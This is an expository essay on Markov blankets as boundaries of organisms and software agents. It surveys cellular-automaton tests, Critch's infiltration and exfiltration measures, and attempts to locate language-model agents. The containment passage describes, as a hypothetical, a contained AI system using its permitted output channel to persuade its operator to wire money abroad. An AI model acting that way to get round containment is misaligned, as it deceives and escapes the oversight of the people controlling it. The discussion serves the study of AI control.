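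**The boundary stays the same over a range of scales.** In the row of twelve coupled units, every threshold between 0.05 and 0.4 gives the same group of six, so the group doesn't depend on choosing the threshold precisely. A boundary that shifts with every small change of threshold is more like the measured length of a coastline, which changes with the length of the ruler.

**The boundary correctly predicts what happens when someone cuts or moves it.** A blanket found by observation supports only limited predictions about such interventions. B is the same blanket whether X drives B and B drives Y, or B drives both. Raising X by one unit in the Gaussian chain raises Y by 0.64 in the first case but has no effect on Y in the second. But if B is the only link, holding it fixed should stop a disturbance of X from reaching Y. This experiment would expose the false boundary in Biehl and colleagues'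 example, where the inside and outside acted on each other directly but the effects cancelled out in the statistics.

Doubrovinski devised a test that combines disturbance with a range of scales for cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. A region counts as "autonomous" if a later region preserves any change made inside it but is almost unaffected by changes to a surrounding collar of cells. A region size is special if autonomous regions of that size last for long periods and over wide ranges of collar width and permitted leakage.

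He tried this on a rule in which each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. Changes to a four-by-four square travel outwards, and a square moving east by one cell per step preserves them in full. Changes to a collar one cell wide also reached the moving square, but the amount varied greatly over time.

| Steps after the change | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
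| Bits that leaked from the collar (of a possible 16) | 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A researcher who looked only after 8 or 16 steps would have concluded that the square had a perfect boundary. The figures are the same for every square of that size, wherever it is and whatever it contains, so this rule has no special regions. The test can therefore give a negative answer, unlike Pearl's rule, which finds a blanket around any set of variables. Doubrovinski has not yet found a rule that gives a positive answer, and suspects that this would require membranes that repair themselves. He also discloses that an AI system formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text, so the work needs independent checking.

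Other studies have met parts of these requirements.

| Study | Other variables tried | Range of scales tried | Boundary or its surroundings disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friston's primordial soup | No | No | Yes, but without equal damage elsewhere for comparison |
| Brain scan in *Parcels and particles* | No, only a rough comparison with anatomy | Three levels, each with different particles | No |
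| Pearson's chemical spots | Flux, then concentrations at the edge | Several widths of band, with no stable edge | No |
| Rajpal and colleagues' ecosystems | No, but several measures of individuality | Many group sizes | No |
| Doubrovinski's automaton | No | Two collar widths and many time steps | Yes |
| Levin's tadpoles | No blanket calculated | No blanket calculated | Yes, by changing voltages |

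The tadpole and gap-junction experiments suggest how to combine the requirements. Biologists could record voltages and calcium levels in a healthy tissue, calculate a blanket from each, and keep only the groups of cells that appear in both over a range of thresholds. Before blocking any gap junctions, they would use these groups to predict, in writing, which cells should stop working with the rest. They would also predict this from anatomy alone, then see which prediction was more accurate.

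## Can a blanket mark the edge of a software agent?

A program should be an easier case than a tadpole, because its code specifies which variables affect which, and an engineer can record them, change them and run the program again. But engineers who apply active inference to machines mostly define the blanket themselves instead of looking for one. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* assumes the conditional independence of internal and external states. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) defines the blanket of a human or digital agent as the pair of its actions and perceptions.

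A designer can still choose badly. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024) points out that a robot can't infer anything about states its designer left out of the model, so it may not cope when another agent changes its surroundings. The paper proposes designing the model around the whole environment, including other agents, instead of around the robot.

These engineers only need the model to be useful, so it doesn't matter to them whether the blanket is also a real boundary. Some AI safety researchers want more than a useful model, because they also worry about agents whose boundaries nobody designed.

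### Directed blankets

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the state of the world at each time step into four parts. The "viscera" V are a system's interior, and the environment E is everything outside it. Between them is a boundary with an active part A, which the viscera mainly control, and a passive part P, which the environment mainly controls. The four parts match Friston's internal, external, active and sensory states, and a perfect boundary rules out the same four direct influences. For a living system, Critch also requires the boundary and viscera to make decisions that maintain this four-part division.

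He calls the result an "approximate directed Markov blanket" and measures leakage in each direction, with a prime marking the next time step:

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E).

Infiltration is how much the environment's present state helps predict the next state of the viscera and active boundary when V, A and P are already known. Exfiltration is the same quantity for outward influences that bypass the boundary.

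Suppose a program copies a one-bit input into its memory at every step, but one time in ten a bug makes it copy an unrelated bit from elsewhere in the computer instead. If both bits are like fair coin tosses, the infiltration is about 0.05 bits per step.

The analyst also has to combine the values from each step into a single figure, and Critch allows either an average or a maximum. If an intruder writes 1,000 random bits directly into a program's memory at one step in a million, the average is 0.001 bits, which is lower than for the harmless bug. The maximum is 1,000 bits, so it is the better choice for an analyst worried about tampering.

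These formulas allow for memory, which a blanket defined at a single moment does not. The sleeping squirrel's next state depends only on its present brain and body, so its memory of where it buried the nut adds no infiltration. A program's stored record of something outside it adds none either.

The figures depend on which histories of the world the analyst considers and on how probable each one is. A server might have a great deal of infiltration in a year when somebody attacks it and none in other years.

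Commenting on Critch's post, Scott Garrabrant doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts, since both sides might control some features and neither might control others. Critch suggested assigning each feature to the side that controls it more, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. This always produces a label, but if a user and an AI assistant edited a document almost equally, a tiny difference would determine whether it was labeled active or passive.

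### Containment and respect

Critch hopes to apply the definition to eight problems in AI safety, including containment (confining an AI system to a few output channels), corrigibility (getting it to cooperate when people correct it) and limiting side effects. He also wants AI systems to respect the boundaries of people and of humanity as a whole. Mutual information and causation don't depend on anyone's tastes, so he thinks parties with different values could agree about whether a boundary is intact. He speculates that groups of living systems tend to develop norms of respecting boundaries for this reason.

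On his account, a boundary can be crossed without being violated. Two paramecia (single-celled organisms) may open their membranes to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other's boundary if each opened because of its own decision-making.

Containment is the clearest application. If the permitted output channel is the active boundary, exfiltration measures whatever gets out by another route. But even zero exfiltration doesn't limit an AI system's reach, because the system could still use the permitted channel to talk its operator into wiring money abroad.

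### Agents that move

In November 2023 the AI researcher Abram Demski argued that Markov blankets can't represent the boundaries of agents, an argument he credited to Sam Eisenstat. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A blanket is a set of nodes in a causal graph of the world.
2. An analyst has to choose the nodes without using their values. Once all the values are known, nothing provides further information about anything else, so any set would trivially be a blanket.
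3. In a graph of basic physical facts, a node represents what is at a particular place and time.
4. Almost anything we would call an agent moves in response to what it encounters, so which nodes it occupies depends on their values.
5. Therefore no fixed set of nodes contains all of the agent and nothing else.

Suppose an animal goes left if it smells food there and right otherwise. A set of nodes along the left path misses the animal whenever it goes right, and a set that covers both paths includes a lot of empty ground. The same difficulty arises for an agent that grows or might never have existed, and for software, since an operating system may load a program into different parts of memory on different days, or never start it.

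An analyst could instead draw a graph with one node for the agent's state at each moment, wherever the agent is. Demski answered that such an analyst must already know what the agent is, and so doesn't need a blanket to find it.

The researcher John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another, not just a fixed set of nodes. For example, the temperature of an animal's skin is a function of the physical state of the world, even though the skin moves. Demski accepted the point and withdrew his endorsement of the original argument.

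Wentworth still thought the simplest version of the proposal lacked an account of where the agent is. Demski thought this criticism went too far, because someone could know that skin temperature, lighting and so on make up a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski was more concerned about causation. The arrows in a causal graph connect its nodes, and a variable calculated from thousands of nodes doesn't automatically have arrows of its own. Critch needs something like those arrows to call one part of the boundary an input and another an output.

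Software has an advantage because the operating system tracks where each program's memory is, so an experimenter can overwrite a program's input wherever it is stored and see what changes. But an agent might be only part of one program or be spread over several. When no record shows where the agent is, Beck and Ramstead's changing labels are one way to look for a moving blanket in data.

Google DeepMind (2022) proposed defining agents by experiment instead, as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. If a researcher swapped the left and right controls of a game, a program that could learn would start pressing the opposite keys, while a recording of earlier key presses would play on unchanged. Such an experiment can help show that a system contains an agent, but finding the agent's edge takes further work.

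### A boundary that every region has

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, treat the world as a computation and the agent as one part of it. Their world is a countable collection of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite list, and the same local rule updates every cell. For any finite set of cells F, a second finite set is a boundary if its contents, together with those of F, always determine what F will contain next. They call F, its boundary and the rule that updates F a "boundaried Markov process".

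In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells, each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell two steps ahead requires its own state and those of the 24 cells around it. Because influence travels one cell per step, a ten-by-ten square has a boundary of 44 cells for predicting one step ahead, 300 for five steps and 44,000 for a hundred.

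Lewandowski and colleagues represent an agent as an automaton with inputs, internal states and outputs. They prove that if the boundary of its internal states coincides with its inputs, the automaton is equivalent to an agent acting on an environment it can only partly observe. This is a standard set-up in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. The condition is hard to meet in the Game of Life. A machine with a single input port would fail it because a stray pattern could hit its side, so every cell around the edge would have to count as an input.

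The definition requires no probabilities or steady state, and it allows loops. But every finite region in such a world has a boundary, even a patch of blank cells, so somebody has to decide which region is the agent, as with causal blankets. The boundary is also one-sided, because it covers what can affect the region, as infiltration does, but not how the region affects everything else.

Pezzulo and Levin offered no formula for the scale of a self, but Lewandowski and colleagues prove a relation between the size of an agent's interior and what it can do. An automaton with three bits of memory has eight internal states, so if its input never changes, its behaviour must start repeating within eight steps. They also define "interactivity", which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Formally, it is how much shorter the shortest program for generating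 the future behaviour becomes once the past is available. The maximum interactivity rises with the agent's capacity.

This is a limit on what an agent can achieve, and a larger agent won't necessarily get near it. In their experiments, neural networks that observed only their own actions tried to maximise an approximation of interactivity. Deep linear networks sustained interactivity and improved considerably with extra layers, but it collapsed in deep networks with a common nonlinear unit, the ReLU. They note that interactivity is not directly tied to control, so it isn't a measure of reach either.

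### Frozen weights and a file of notes

A language model shows how this kind of boundary differs from a statistical one. Most of the model consists of weights, often billions of numbers, which are learned in training and usually stay the same while people use the model. Because a quantity that never varies carries no information about anything, a test of conditional independence gives the same result whether the analyst puts the weights inside the agent, on its blanket or outside it. By Critch's measure, moving them into the environment would add no infiltration unless the analyst also considered histories in which the weights were different.

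The weights, which are the largest part of the system and explain most of its behaviour, could therefore lie outside a perfect blanket. Lewandowski and colleagues' definition doesn't allow this, because their boundary has to work for every possible state of the world, including states with different weights, so if the weights are not internal, they must be in the boundary.

Some AI agents keep a file of notes, much as Otto keeps a notebook. An analyst can treat the file as internal if only the agent can write to it. If a colleague can edit it too, the environment affects it directly, so the analyst has to put it in the passive boundary. An administrator could therefore move the agent's boundary by changing a file permission. The permissions show which influences are possible more clearly than anything in Otto's case does, but we would still need a reason to count the notes as part of the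 agent.

### The user and the device

Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, model a user and a computer as two agents, each part of the other's environment. They suggest that when a user hands a task to an intelligent tool, the user's blanket in effect shrinks, because the user no longer controls certain actions or attends to certain sensations. They propose using statistical methods to infer the boundary between human and computer from data and track how it shifts, partly because such shifts may accompany a loss of autonomy.

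They didn't try this on data, and describe their work as a theory paper "without implementations, evaluations or results". They expect data to be difficult to collect with small groups of users and easier once people use devices that record their interactions. But a log of keystrokes and screen contents would cover only the blanket and the computer's side. Testing whether the blanket screens off the user would also require data about what happened inside the user.

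The result might be hard to interpret even with good data. A driver who switches on automatic steering no longer turns the wheel or watches the lane markings, so on this account the driver's extent shrinks. But the car still goes where the driver chooses, so the driver's reach is much the same.

### Searching without labels

The nearest thing to a calculation for software agents comes from Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*. He simulated simple controllers in a shared environment, recorded all their variables without labels, and wrote a program to find the agents:

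1. Discard variables that hardly change.
2. Group the rest into clusters that share a lot of information.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage.
4. If the test fails, try again with fewer clusters.
5. Label the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal.

When agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, the program quickly merged them into one. It also merged agents that did exactly the same thing. For example, it treated several solar panels in different places, all responding identically to the sun, as a single agent with a valid blanket. By the same logic, a thousand copies of a program that received identical inputs would be one agent. Functional decision theory, in which an agent treats everything that runs its decision procedure as itself, has a similar consequence. Critch objects that this only moves the problem of drawing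 boundaries from physical space into a space of algorithms.

Zarncke says that the method can't yet discover agents in real-world data. He expects particular trouble with language models, which may run across many computers and depend on human operators. The method's first step would also discard a model's frozen weights.

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) groups AI agents by the mutual information between their internal representations. Two agents that never communicate can score highly because they received the same input, so the measure doesn't test for a blanket around the group. A working draft, *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), argues that in systems under selection pressure, blankets form at the scale where a description captures the most about cause and effect. If that were true of trained programs, analysts would have a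 reason to prefer that scale.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published calculation of a Markov blanket for an AI system that people actually use.

### Size without space

Even if someone calculated a software agent's blanket, it might have no spatial size, because a program's code determines how its variables interact, regardless of where the computer stores them. Critch says his four parts need not be distinct regions of space. Lewandowski and colleagues require each cell to have a label but don't require distances between cells, although the Game of Life has them.

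Nesting doesn't depend on distance, because one set of variables can contain another wherever they are. A subroutine's variables can be part of a program, and the program's variables can be part of a group of programs that exchange messages. At each level, an engineer can check which outside variables directly affect those inside.

Size is harder to define. A model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4, but the two versions may behave almost identically. The number of levels can be just as arbitrary. A programmer who moves a few lines of code into a new subroutine adds a level without changing what the program does, and the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, may remove that level before the program runs.
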